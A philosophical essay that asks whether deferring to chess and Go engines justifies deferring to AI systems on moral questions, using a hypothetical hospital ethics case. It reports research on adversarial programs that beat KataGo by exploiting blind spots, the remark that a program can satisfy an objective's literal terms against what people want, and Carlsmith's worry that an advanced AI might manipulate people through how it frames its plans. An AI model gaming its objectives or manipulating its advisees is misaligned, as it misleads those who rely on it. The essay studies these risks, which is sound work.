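# Game engines and AI moral judgment: does the case for deferring to one carry over to the other?

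## What is it to defer to a game engine, or to a machine on a moral question?

A game engine is a program that plays a game such as chess or Go and can rate positions and moves. The best engines are far stronger than any human player. Doknjas writes in *The AI Revolution in Chess* that top chess players spend most of their study time preparing openings with engines. They also revise their views when an engine disagrees. Some philosophers and AI researchers think people might one day have reason to treat capable AI systems the same way on other questions, including moral ones. The most general form of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises the principle as saying that the beliefs of a superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field) are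 more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

Two invented cases illustrate the comparison. A grandmaster has played the same opening line for years, but her engine rates the resulting position as losing. She studies it for an evening and cannot see what is wrong, but drops the line anyway. In the second case, a hospital ethics committee has a rule that when intensive-care beds run short, the next free bed goes to the patient with the best predicted chance of survival. The hospital consults an AI system, and the answer is that the rule is unjust to people whose long-standing illnesses lower their predicted chances. The committee gives up the rule, even though its members still cannot see the injustice after an evening of discussion.

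Chess players would find it ordinary to defer to an engine about a move. Many people would call it an abdication to defer to a machine on a moral question, though it is not obvious that they would be right.

### What an engine's evaluation means

An engine's evaluation is its estimate, reached by search, of the expected result of a game from a given position. In the simplest version, as the developers of the leading chess engine Stockfish explain it, the program goes through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on to some depth. It gives each final position a number and picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best answers. Chess has too many moves for this method to look further than perhaps eight or ten half-moves. Stockfish therefore discards more than 90% of the moves and searches the rest much deeper, though it misses some short checkmates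 that the simple method would find.

On Stockfish's scale, an evaluation of +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances and a nearly certain draw. The developers fitted the scale to games that Stockfish played against itself, so the percentages hold for an equally strong opponent at one particular speed of play. When the grandmaster sees "losing" on her screen, it is a forecast of what would happen if two very strong players carried on from there. KataGo, the leading Go engine, forecasts the margin in points as well as the chance of winning. Stockfish gives evaluations and a best move, but no reasons for them. The "blunder" and "brilliant" labels that players see online come from the websites.

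In games, "superhuman" means stronger than the best human players. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), but he had a two-stone handicap in every game. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed about the match in *go lives*, puts that head start at roughly 18 points. Before the match, Shin said that beating an AI in an even game is currently impossible (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*). In chess the gap is so wide that Stockfish's developers think it almost impossible to place their engine on the human rating scale, because some human would first have to score a handful of draws and wins against it.

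KataGo still misjudges some very complicated fights over whether a group of stones lives or dies, and volunteers collect such positions to train it on them. Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games but could not match its accuracy in judging which of two messy positions is better. The grandmaster relies on an engine for that kind of judgment when she drops her opening.

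### Deferring in belief and deferring in action

To defer is to accept a judgment because of its source, not because one sees the reasons for it. A grandmaster who plays through an engine's main line and finds the refutation of a move learns from the engine without deferring to it.

The difference between deferring and being persuaded is harder to see from outside. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment with 18 moral dilemmas, an AI's recommendations influenced participants more when they came with reasoning, and then about as much as social pressure from other people did. Some participants presumably found the reasons good, which is ordinary persuasion. Others may have been swayed merely by the fact that a machine could argue. The paper is consistent with both explanations, since it also points to the discomfort people feel when they disagree with a system that appears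 to reason.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference as reliance on another because one perceives it as more capable than oneself. This covers people who defer to charlatans, but for deference to be reasonable, the perception should also be true. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, includes this requirement in his definition of a recognised epistemic authority as a source that someone correctly believes to be in a substantially better position than they are, on a given subject and at a given time. So a source that is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whose work set much of the current debate, allows that an object or even a strategy can be an authority, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* notes.

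Deferring in action differs from deferring in belief. Jäger retells a story of the philosopher Bocheński, who carefully planned a long flight as a trainee pilot. His instructor called the plan nonsense, named a different altitude and route, gave no reasons and took off. Bocheński followed. He could have done so while still thinking his own plan perfectly good, because obeying an order doesn't require trusting that it is the right one. Believing what someone says does require trusting them for the truth.

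In chess, too, accepting a judgment is different from acting on it. A grandmaster may accept that a line is losing and still play it against an opponent who is unlikely to find the refutation. The hospital committee might act on the system's judgment without accepting it, suspending its rule out of caution while every member still thinks the rule fair. Various reasons could justify that, such as fear of doing a serious wrong or the need for a single policy across several hospitals. The more demanding proposal is that the members should *believe* the rule is unjust because the system judged it so.

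### Replacing one's own reasons, or adding to them

Zagzebski holds that when a source really is an authority, its belief should replace the reasons one already had. She adapted this idea, known as preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Jäger splits it into two demands: one must adopt the authority's view, and the fact that the authority holds it must replace all of one's own reasons on the question.

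The main argument for preemption appeals to track records. Suppose an engine is right 90% of the time on some kind of yes-or-no question, and a player is right 70% of the time. If she always follows the engine, she will also be right 90% of the time. If she overrules it whenever her own view feels convincing enough, she will do worse, because the engine is more likely to be right when they disagree. It is right in about 79% of those cases if their errors are independent and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Raz concludes that one can reach the authority's level only by letting its judgment preempt one's own altogether.

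The same numbers support the demand to adopt the engine's view better than they support the demand to discard one's own reasons. A player who keeps her own opinion in the calculation will still side with the engine every time in this example. But because her opinion carries information, she will be about 95% confident when they agree and 79% confident when they disagree, whereas preemption would have her at 90% in both cases. Jäger reports a similar argument from Katherine Dormandy that an authority's word together with an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's word alone.

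On the total-evidence view, then, one weighs the authority's judgment together with one's own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends it for machines. He accepts that some AI systems may qualify as authorities, and he sees why preemption tempts people in their case, since a narrow system does not tire and may have an excellent record. He argues, however, that the usual objections to preemption get worse. An opaque system with an impressive record invites users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It lacks the hesitations and visible slips by which people catch a failing human expert. And a doctor who discards her own reasons in favour of a bare verdict ends up with no medical reasons at all. (This last worry fits Stockfish or an image classifier better than a language model, which will supply reasons on request, whether or not they had anything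 to do with its answer.)

Under Lange's rule, users should defer to a recognised artificial authority by default. They should withhold or revisit that deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or recurring error, if a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees, or if they have reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

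Chess and Go supply examples of each. Official Stockfish plays only standard chess and Fischer Random (chess with a shuffled starting position), so other variants are outside its domain. Recurring error appeared in older chess engines, which tended to overrate extra material. Doknjas reports that in one line of the Catalan opening, they favoured Black's extra pawn and neglected White's long-term initiative, while newer engines judged the line highly dubious. A player who consulted both kinds faced a conflict of authorities. An example of missing reasons comes from KataGo's second game against Shin, in which, Morse reports, it entered a famously difficult corner sequence. Shin had memorised the answers, and nothing in KataGo's inputs allowed for that.

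For the hospital committee, the obvious difficulty is domain mismatch. If the hospital tested its system on predicting survival, good results are no evidence that it judges justice well. The other grounds could easily apply too. The system might change its verdict when someone rewords the question, a second system or an experienced clinical ethicist might judge the rule fair, or the members might know that local patients' groups chose this rule after the last shortage.

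Lange's account contains a slight tension. His definition makes the machine's output one reason among the user's own, yet under his rule the user defers whenever none of the four grounds is present, and so reaches the same belief that preemption would recommend. The practical difference between his account and preemption therefore depends largely on how often the grounds arise. Lange expects them to matter a lot. He thinks few current systems meet the conditions for authority, and that narrow medical-imaging systems come close when they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can second-guess odd results.

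### Pure and impure moral deference

Much of what looks like moral deference is deference about something else. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes John, who believes that he ought to donate to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar but does not know which one that is. He asks his friend Stephanie, who works in the non-profit sector, and donates where she tells him to. Nobody finds this suspicious, because John relies on Stephanie only for a fact and the moral view is his own. In another case, John worries that his irritation with a disruptive student will make him grade too harshly, so he defers to a colleague about the mark. He does so because she is in a better state to apply moral principles, though hers are no better than his.

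These are cases of impure moral deference. In pure moral deference, a term from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, a person defers on the moral question itself to an adviser who has no advantage in non-moral facts, freedom from bias or clarity of mind. In the paper's example, John slaps a colleague at a seminar, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him it was permissible. Most people find this odd, even many who believe there are moral facts for an expert to know.

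In the hospital case, the committee may or may not be deferring on a moral question. If it drops its rule because the system has found that the survival score underestimates the chances of patients with kidney disease, it has accepted a correction about medicine. Or perhaps the members were exhausted when they wrote the rule, and the system's answer is what they would have said after a night's sleep. In a pure case of moral deference, the members are rested and impartial and have all the system's information about the patients and the score. The only disagreement left is whether it is fair to count a long-standing illness against someone.

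In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Schneier separates fact-based questions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, from questions about the right thing to do, which he regards as human ones. The distinction is useful but a bit too sharp for a hospital, where the fairness of a rule depends partly on how it affects patients. A machine could help enormously in working out those effects even if it had nothing to teach anyone about fairness.

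### The argument from engines

The case for carrying deference over from games to ethics comes to this:

1. Engines earned deference by showing that they judge positions better than the best human players do.
2. An AI system could show that it judges moral questions better than thoughtful people do.
3. So an AI system could earn deference on moral questions.

Engines met the first premise in games whose results anyone could look up. Most of the dispute is about the second. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, supports it conditionally, arguing that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* adds that philosophy needs few physical experiments and that people know plenty of things they cannot directly verify, so the lack of a direct test need not stop an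 AI from becoming good at it. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist quoted in Falk's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, goes further and credits existing language models with a "superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations". He reasons that they have taken in far more books and social experience than any one person could.

But the second premise requires showing that a machine is better at ethics. Bostrom and Forethought only give reasons to think one could be, and Hagendorff's argument is about what went into the models, which doesn't measure how good their verdicts are. A system might be morally wiser than everyone on the hospital committee, and the committee might still have no way to tell it apart from one that is merely fluent and confident.

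The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that demonstrated superiority earns deference in ethics as it does in chess. Tsai and Ku (2024) dispute this in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it* (phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom). They argue that even when a superintelligence is available, people should exercise their own rational capacity as much as possible while heeding its output, an attitude they call epistemic heed.

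Four features of chess and Go make it possible to show that engines play better than humans. The rules are fixed, so everyone knows which moves are legal throughout a game. The objective is agreed, so everyone counts the same things as a win. Outcomes are decisive, so opinions about the quality of play can't change the result. Play is repeatable, so anyone who suspects a lucky win can replay the same position as often as needed.

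## What made trusting chess and Go engines reasonable?

The grandmaster who drops her opening cannot see why it loses, so her confidence in the engine has to come from its record against strong players. Fixed rules, an agreed objective, decisive outcomes and repeatable play each contributed differently to that record.

### Fixed rules let a program look ahead exactly

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in a position and what the board looks like after each one. A program that contains the rules can therefore follow a line of play without playing it against anyone. When Stockfish evaluates a position twenty half-moves away, its evaluation may be wrong, but those moves do lead to that position. A doctor planning the next few steps of a treatment, by contrast, can be wrong about what each step will do to the patient.

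DeepMind gave its Go program AlphaGo Zero little besides the rules to start from, and no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) lists the program's starting knowledge: the legal moves, the position that follows from each move, a way to score finished games, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change how Go works.

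Even Go's rules needed some adjustment before a program could use them. Under the scoring that people use, players can stop while part of the board is still unsettled, which leaves the score poorly defined. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a result for any board, and limited games to 722 moves. They used Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games.

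Because the rules of chess are fixed, a program can work out the exact result of positions in a small part of the game. An endgame tablebase is a database that records the result of every possible position with only a few pieces left, assuming perfect play by both sides. To build one, a program lists every legal position with, say, a king and rook against a king. It marks checkmates as lost for the side to move and stalemates as drawn. It then works backwards, marking a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program repeats this step until nothing changes, then marks the remaining positions as draws.

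Complete tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. They involve no estimates, so they can show that an engine or a tradition of experts was wrong. For example, chess players long believed that two bishops could not usually beat a lone knight, but tablebases showed that they usually can. Such answers are exact only for a given set of rules. Some of those wins take more than fifty moves without a capture, and under tournament rules the defender could claim a draw first.

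Chess as a whole has far too many positions for this method. No tablebase covers the grandmaster's opening, so the evidence about it has to come from games.

### An agreed objective, and results that need no judge

All chess players count checkmate as a win, even though they disagree about style and some find engine games ugly. This was the rule long before engines existed, so nobody could dismiss an engine's victories as success at some other game. Because the objective is shared, an engine's evaluation of a 50% chance of winning also refers to the same outcome for a beginner, a world champion and a program.

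People can agree on an objective that leaves out things some of them care about. In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. AlphaGo Zero's training scored each game +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so it did not favour larger margins. A player who wanted to win by as many points as possible would have had less reason to copy its moves late in a game it was winning.

The final position in chess or Go determines who won, whatever experts thought of the moves. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line that Go players learn to play only on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London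 office, remembers that he and his colleagues spent the next hour or two trying to work out the program's plan.

AlphaGo won the game, though professionals marking each move as it was played would probably have given Move 37 a poor mark. The win didn't prove that the move was good, since a player can win despite a bad move. But AlphaGo's standing as a player depended on the result, which the professionals' surprise didn't affect.

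### Repeatable play turns results into ratings

One win may be luck. A long match separates luck from skill, and the Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, turns the score into a measure of relative strength. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give E = 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91.

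The formula can also convert a match score into a rating difference. Suppose a new engine scores 64 points in 100 games against an old one. Solving for D gives 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or almost exactly 100 rating points. Luck is an unlikely explanation for this result. If the engines were equal and no games were drawn, the new engine's score would average 50, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points. A score of 64 is 2.8 standard errors above that average, and equal engines would produce a score that high in about one match out of 300. Draws reduce the spread, so the same score with many draws would be stronger evidence that the new engine is better.

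The match is weaker evidence about the size of the lead. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30 to 175 rating points, and narrowing it takes more games. In a ten-game match, a 64% score would be less than one standard error above even and would not be a good reason to change engines.

These calculations assume that the games are separate trials. Two programs that always choose the same move in the same position could play the same game a hundred times, and the hundred results would give no more information than one. Testers therefore start engine matches from a variety of openings. Repeatable play means that players can face the same kind of test again under the same conditions, with enough variation for each game to add information.

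### How a final result trains the evaluation of a single position

A professional game of Go lasts over 200 moves on average, and the result alone doesn't show which moves were good. Older chess programs dealt with this problem with human help. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe the strongest chess programs of the time as relying on evaluation functions that human experts had refined by hand over several decades. AlphaGo Zero learned its evaluations by playing against itself, starting from random moves.

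AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network with two outputs for any position: a probability for each possible move, and a value that estimates who will win. Before each move in training, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulated lines, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and this usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestions. It plays on until the game ends, then labels every position in the game with the final result from the point of view of the side to move. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

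l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here l is the loss, a measure of error. The result z is +1 if the side to move went on to win and −1 if it lost, and v is the network's prediction of z. The vector p contains the network's probabilities for the possible moves, and π contains the probabilities the search produced. The term −π·log p is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities in p, weighted by π, with the sign reversed. It is smallest when p matches π. The symbol θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.0001). The last term discourages large parameters, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

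The first term turns game results into evaluations of positions. Suppose the network gives the same value, v, to a thousand similar positions, and the side to move wins 800 of those games and loses 200. Each result is a crude label for its position, because some of the positions came from games that the player lost through a mistake fifty moves later. But the average squared error is 0.8(1 − v)² + 0.2(−1 − v)², which is smallest at v = 0.6. On a scale from −1 to +1, that corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. Later blunders by either side partly cancel out over many games, so the value estimates how good the position was for players of that strength.

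The second term contains no information from outside the program, since it only trains the network to imitate the program's own search. Without z, the game's final result, the network and the search could converge on moves that lose. The final result and the game rules that the search applies prevent this.

Silver and colleagues also used results to decide which version of the network to keep. Each new version played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them (220 games, two standard errors above an even score). They checked the program's decisions to resign, too. In 10% of the self-play games, they turned resignation off and played to the end to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and they kept that rate below 5%.

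After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1, under the same match conditions. The Elo formula gives no finite lead for a perfect score, but a cautious estimate is at least 600 points. A lead of that size means winning about 97% of games, and a program with that winning rate would win 100 in a row only about 5% of the time. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

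These last two programs earned ratings of 5,185 and 4,858 in games at five seconds a move. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead implied that it would win 87 games in 100. It won 89 in a match with two hours per player, so the fast games closely predicted the result of the slow match.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games. But it played worse, and the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Ranking the two programs by their agreement with experts would therefore have put the weaker one first.

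### How human experts changed

If engines judge positions better than people do, people who study with them should improve. Game results can't easily show this, because every game between two professionals has one winner and one loser, however well professionals play overall. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, therefore used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, they compared KataGo's estimated win rate after the human's move with its estimate after its own preferred move. A move that matched KataGo's choice scored 100, and a move with an estimated win rate three percentage points lower scored 97.

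The quality of Go players' moves changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then rose sharply. After adjusting for differences between players and between stages of the game, Shin and colleagues estimated that ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of estimated win rate each. Each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so against an opponent who had not improved, the gains would add up to very roughly 18 percentage points by move 60.

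Players also became more original. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game in the database. After 2016 and 2017, this move tended to come sooner than the earlier trend predicted. Novel moves also improved, from about 0.61 points worse than ordinary moves on average before superhuman programs arrived to about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

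Memorised engine moves explain at most part of this improvement. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves made just after an opponent had departed from the engine's line also improved, and a memorised sequence would not have helped there. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that engines caused the change, and Shin and colleagues say only that engines may have caused it.

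Another difficulty is that an AI, KataGo, graded the moves. If professionals had only adopted engines' style of play, KataGo would have given them higher grades whether or not they played any better. The grades are still some evidence of how well they played, because KataGo's record of wins shows its strength independently of those grades.

An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), checks more directly whether a Go engine's evaluations correspond to success in games between humans. It defines a "Human-AI Gap" as the engine's evaluation after its own move minus its evaluation after the human's move. The paper uses the engine Leela Zero to compute this gap for 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points. Winners had smaller gaps than losers, so the engine's evaluations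 did correspond to success.

The gap hardly changed after the Lee Sedol match, when professionals could see AlphaGo's moves. It fell clearly, but only in the first 50 moves of the game, after Leela Zero became available to everyone in October 2017. Professionals in military service, who had no access to the engines, showed no improvement, which makes it more plausible that the engines caused the improvement in the others.

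Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from seeing an AI's reasoning, not just its actions. "Reasoning" may be too strong a word here. An open-source engine shows the lines it expects and its win rate for each candidate move, in any position a user enters. The improvement could have come from those lines, or simply from players being able to check their own positions as often as they liked. Either way, professionals' own judgment improved, since they normally play without an engine. The paper's other example is closer to plain deference. A 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online match in 2020, and her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.0 points, compared with 2.4 in her other games.

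### Where the record stops supporting trust

An engine's record of wins is evidence of its overall strength. The record supports the engine's evaluation of a particular position only to the extent that the position resembles those in the games it played. An engine could misjudge one kind of position every time and still win nearly all its games if that kind of position hardly ever came up.

KataGo has a weakness of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could query a copy of KataGo's network and learned from games against it. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to 4,096 search steps per move, a level the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best humans. When they raised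 the setting to ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it defeats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own winning chance at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of his games without computer help.

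Elo ratings cannot represent this result. A score of 97.3% would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, which is far stronger than any amateur, so the adversary should easily beat amateurs. Ratings on a single scale require that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. This works well for players who are all trying to play good Go, but it fails for a program that has learned a single opponent's blind spot.

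KataGo's main developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, which stopped the original adversary but not new ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained another adversary that won 56% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of May 2024, even at 65,536 search steps per move. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The resulting network could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it at 512 steps. A Go program with a different type of neural network had the same weakness.

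Tseng and colleagues ruled out the network type and suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in the positions those games tend to reach. Training does little to correct its errors in positions that hardly ever occur, because they add almost nothing to the average loss.

None of this gives the grandmaster much reason to distrust her engine about an ordinary opening. The adversary had to search for the weakness, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in the three years that enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo. But someone who asks KataGo about a large ring of stones should not rely on the answer, even if it shows a 99% chance of winning. The failure was also easy to establish. The adversary captured the stones and won, so nobody had to decide whether KataGo's judgment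 or its critics' was better.

Even when an engine's evaluation is correct, its top move may not be best for a player who can't follow it up as well as the engine would. Suppose a move has an expected score of 0.75 if the player then finds five difficult replies in a row, but loses if she misses any of them. If she finds each reply 90% of the time, she finds all five 59% of the time, and her expected score drops to about 0.44. She would do better with a quieter move that has an expected score of 0.60 and an easy follow-up, though the engine ranks it lower.

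Dharna and colleagues report a related case from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. The expert Markus Zijlstra played against Diplodocus, a program from Meta, and adopted some of its ideas. He still refuses to copy its full opening as Germany, which stakes everything on an alliance with France. He suspects the opening would improve his average result, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. His refusal is reasonable because he also cares about consistency.

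### What would be lost without each condition

If players could vote to change the rules of chess mid-game, they would still know at the end who had won, and a program might still build up a winning record. But the program could no longer calculate where a line of moves leads, tablebases would be worthless, and results from earlier games would count for less because those games followed different rules. Trust would grow slowly and would have to rest almost entirely on results.

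Without an agreed objective, people could still play the games, but there would be no single z to train on. Someone would have to choose a substitute, and players who cared about something else would have no reason to defer to the resulting program. Something close to this happened in Go, in another experiment by Wang and colleagues. An adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by tricking it into ending the game early. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a few stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. Human players would ordinarily have removed those stones as dead and given KataGo the game. More generally, Dharna and colleagues write that when an objective only roughly matches what people want, a program can use the same inventiveness that produced Move 37 to satisfy the objective's literal terms.

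If games couldn't be repeated, we might have only one game by which to compare two engines. Suppose one engine is 100 rating points stronger, but we don't know which. If the first engine wins a single game, the odds that it is the stronger one are only 64 to 36. If it wins 64 games out of 100, the odds are about ten million to one. Self-play would also be impossible, because the value estimate depends on averaging very many results.

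The case for trusting engines would suffer most without decisive outcomes. Even with fixed rules, an agreed aim of playing well and unlimited games, a panel of experts would have to judge who had done better. Playing more games would then give a more precise measure of what the panel liked. A program trained on the panel's verdicts would learn to play in ways the panel liked, including any mistakes the experts shared. Silver and colleagues trained a network on human moves, and it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did. A panel of professionals might well have ranked that network above AlphaGo Zero, and players would then have deferred to the weaker program.

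## Does ethics have fixed rules and an agreed objective?

Moral rules and the rules of chess both change, but people often describe a change in moral rules as the correction of a mistake. In chess, the bishop jumped exactly two squares along a diagonal until the late fifteenth century, when new rules let it move as far as the diagonal was clear. The players who adopted the change had started to play a different game, and much of what they knew about the old one no longer applied. They had not discovered that earlier players were moving the bishop wrongly.

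### Rules that make a game and rules that sum up experience

John Rawls (1955) argues in *Two Concepts of Rules* that some rules create the activity they govern, which he calls a practice. Anyone can throw a ball or run across a field, but nobody can steal a base outside a game of baseball, because the rules define what stealing a base is. If a batter asks for a fourth strike, arguing that it would be best on this occasion, people will assume he is joking. He could argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but he would then be proposing a change to the rules, and he would still get only three strikes under the current ones.

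Other rules summarise earlier decisions. Rawls imagines someone who decides it is best not to tell a dying patient what the illness is, and who turns this and similar decisions into a general rule. The patient would be dying and asking about the illness even if no one had such a rule. So it always makes sense to ask whether the rule rests on a mistake, or whether this patient is an exception. Many doctors followed a rule like this when Rawls was writing. Most doctors now think following it wronged patients, and regard giving it up as moral progress.

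Rawls suspects that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life. Promising and punishment are his main exceptions, since no form of words would be a promise without the practice of promising. But the rules of promising are looser than those of chess. Nobody has codified them, and people with different upbringings disagree about which excuses release someone from a promise. People can also question a whole practice within ethics, for example by asking whether our way of punishing people is just, while the question of whether chess is a good game falls outside chess.

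Chess and Go also have summarising rules. Chess beginners learn not to bring the queen out early, and Go players learned to play certain moves on the third or fourth line until AlphaGo played one on the fifth. Engines have overturned many such maxims without changing the rules of either game. If most moral rules are more like maxims than like the rules of a game, a machine could still improve on them even though they change. It might even be good at finding the bad ones. But a maxim is good or bad advice only in relation to some aim, and Go players could reconsider their maxims because they all wanted to win. In Rawls's discussion, summarising rules serve the utilitarian aim of benefiting people as much as possible, which many people reject or regard as only one aim among several.

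For the nurse on duty, the hospital committee's rule about beds is fixed, like a rule of baseball. She has to apply it, and can't give the bed to someone else even if that would be best overall. A program could do her part of the job very well. But the committee, like a legislator, has to decide what the rule should be, and a chess grandmaster never asks her engine to do anything like that.

### Unfamiliar cases

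Fixed rules also settle what happens in positions nobody has seen before. KataGo misjudged large rings of stones because they rarely came up in its training, but the rules of Go still determined which stones its opponent could capture. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, doubts that every unfamiliar moral case has an answer already fixed in this way. He describes much of philosophy as deciding how to extend concepts beyond the cases in which people learned them. For example, a philosopher proposes a theory of right action, tests it on odd cases, and then adjusts the theory or gives up some of her intuitions until the two fit together.

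Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. People with different values will give different answers, but he argues that people who start from the same values could also extend them differently. Suppose two people agree that nobody may experiment on unwilling humans. One thinks this is because humans can suffer, and the other because members of a community owe each other protection. They could always agree about human subjects and discover that they disagree only when someone asks about pigs.

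Carlsmith thinks there may be no single correct extension in such a case. People might still care a lot that a machine extends their concepts the way they would, even though they couldn't describe that way well. Teaching a machine ethics would then be less like teaching it mathematics than raising it in a particular culture. He doesn't rule out that one method is objectively right. But if he is correct about the pigs, a system could be extremely good at moral reasoning and reach a conclusion that the people consulting it would reject, without either side having made an error.

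The hospital's question is an example. The committee members know that turning a patient away because she uses a wheelchair would be discrimination. It is less clear whether a survival score discriminates when it ranks her lower for a kidney disease that reduces her chance of survival. The members' concept of discrimination comes largely from cases of prejudice, and no one involved in this case is prejudiced.

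Asking people may not settle such questions either. Carlsmith's main worry is manipulation. An advanced AI might predict that people would approve of some way of influencing them if it described the plan one way and object if it described it another, so its choice of description would already influence their answer. He also suggests that less may be at stake in strange cases. Someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive. This is little help with pigs or intensive-care beds, where a great deal is at stake whether or not the concepts fit neatly.

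Richardson (2024) argues in *Value Magnetism* that factors partly independent of our values settle some disputes about which concepts we ought to use. This gives some reason to doubt that it all depends on what people happen to care about. Pain might be such a factor in the pig case. If pigs suffer much as humans do, a concept of cruelty that leaves them out seems to miss something, even if it suits the people who use it.

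### What would count as winning?

A chess player deliberates only about how to win, such as whether an extra pawn or a better position would help her more. In ordinary life, people also deliberate about which goals to pursue. They may realise that a goal they have cherished for years is worthless, or start to care about something new. Nguyen (2023), in *Games Unlike Life*, takes this contrast from a fellow philosopher, Elijah Millgram.

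Nguyen replies that players do deliberate about ends, just not during the game. Several people at a climbing gym may attempt the same route, one to improve her footwork, another because the movement feels graceful, and a third to show off. They share what he calls a local goal, getting up the wall, but have different larger purposes. Stockfish's evaluation likewise concerns the local goal of winning, not whether the grandmaster should spend her life on chess. Moral questions are often about larger purposes, so a moral adviser can't take the goal as given the way Stockfish does.

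Supplying ethics with a goal can go wrong in the way that *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes. Value capture happens when someone with rich or half-formed values adopts a simplified version from outside, often a number, and lets it dominate their decisions. A relative of Nguyen's went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, and they skipped the opera because it didn't involve enough steps. Sociologists found something similar after *US News and World Report* began to rank American law schools. Applicants used to ask which of several different kinds of school suited them, but most came to assume they should go to the highest-ranked one that would admit them.

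Groups are vulnerable too, and warnings may not protect them. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments mostly ignored the report and became very keen to move up the list, although doing so brought no concrete reward.

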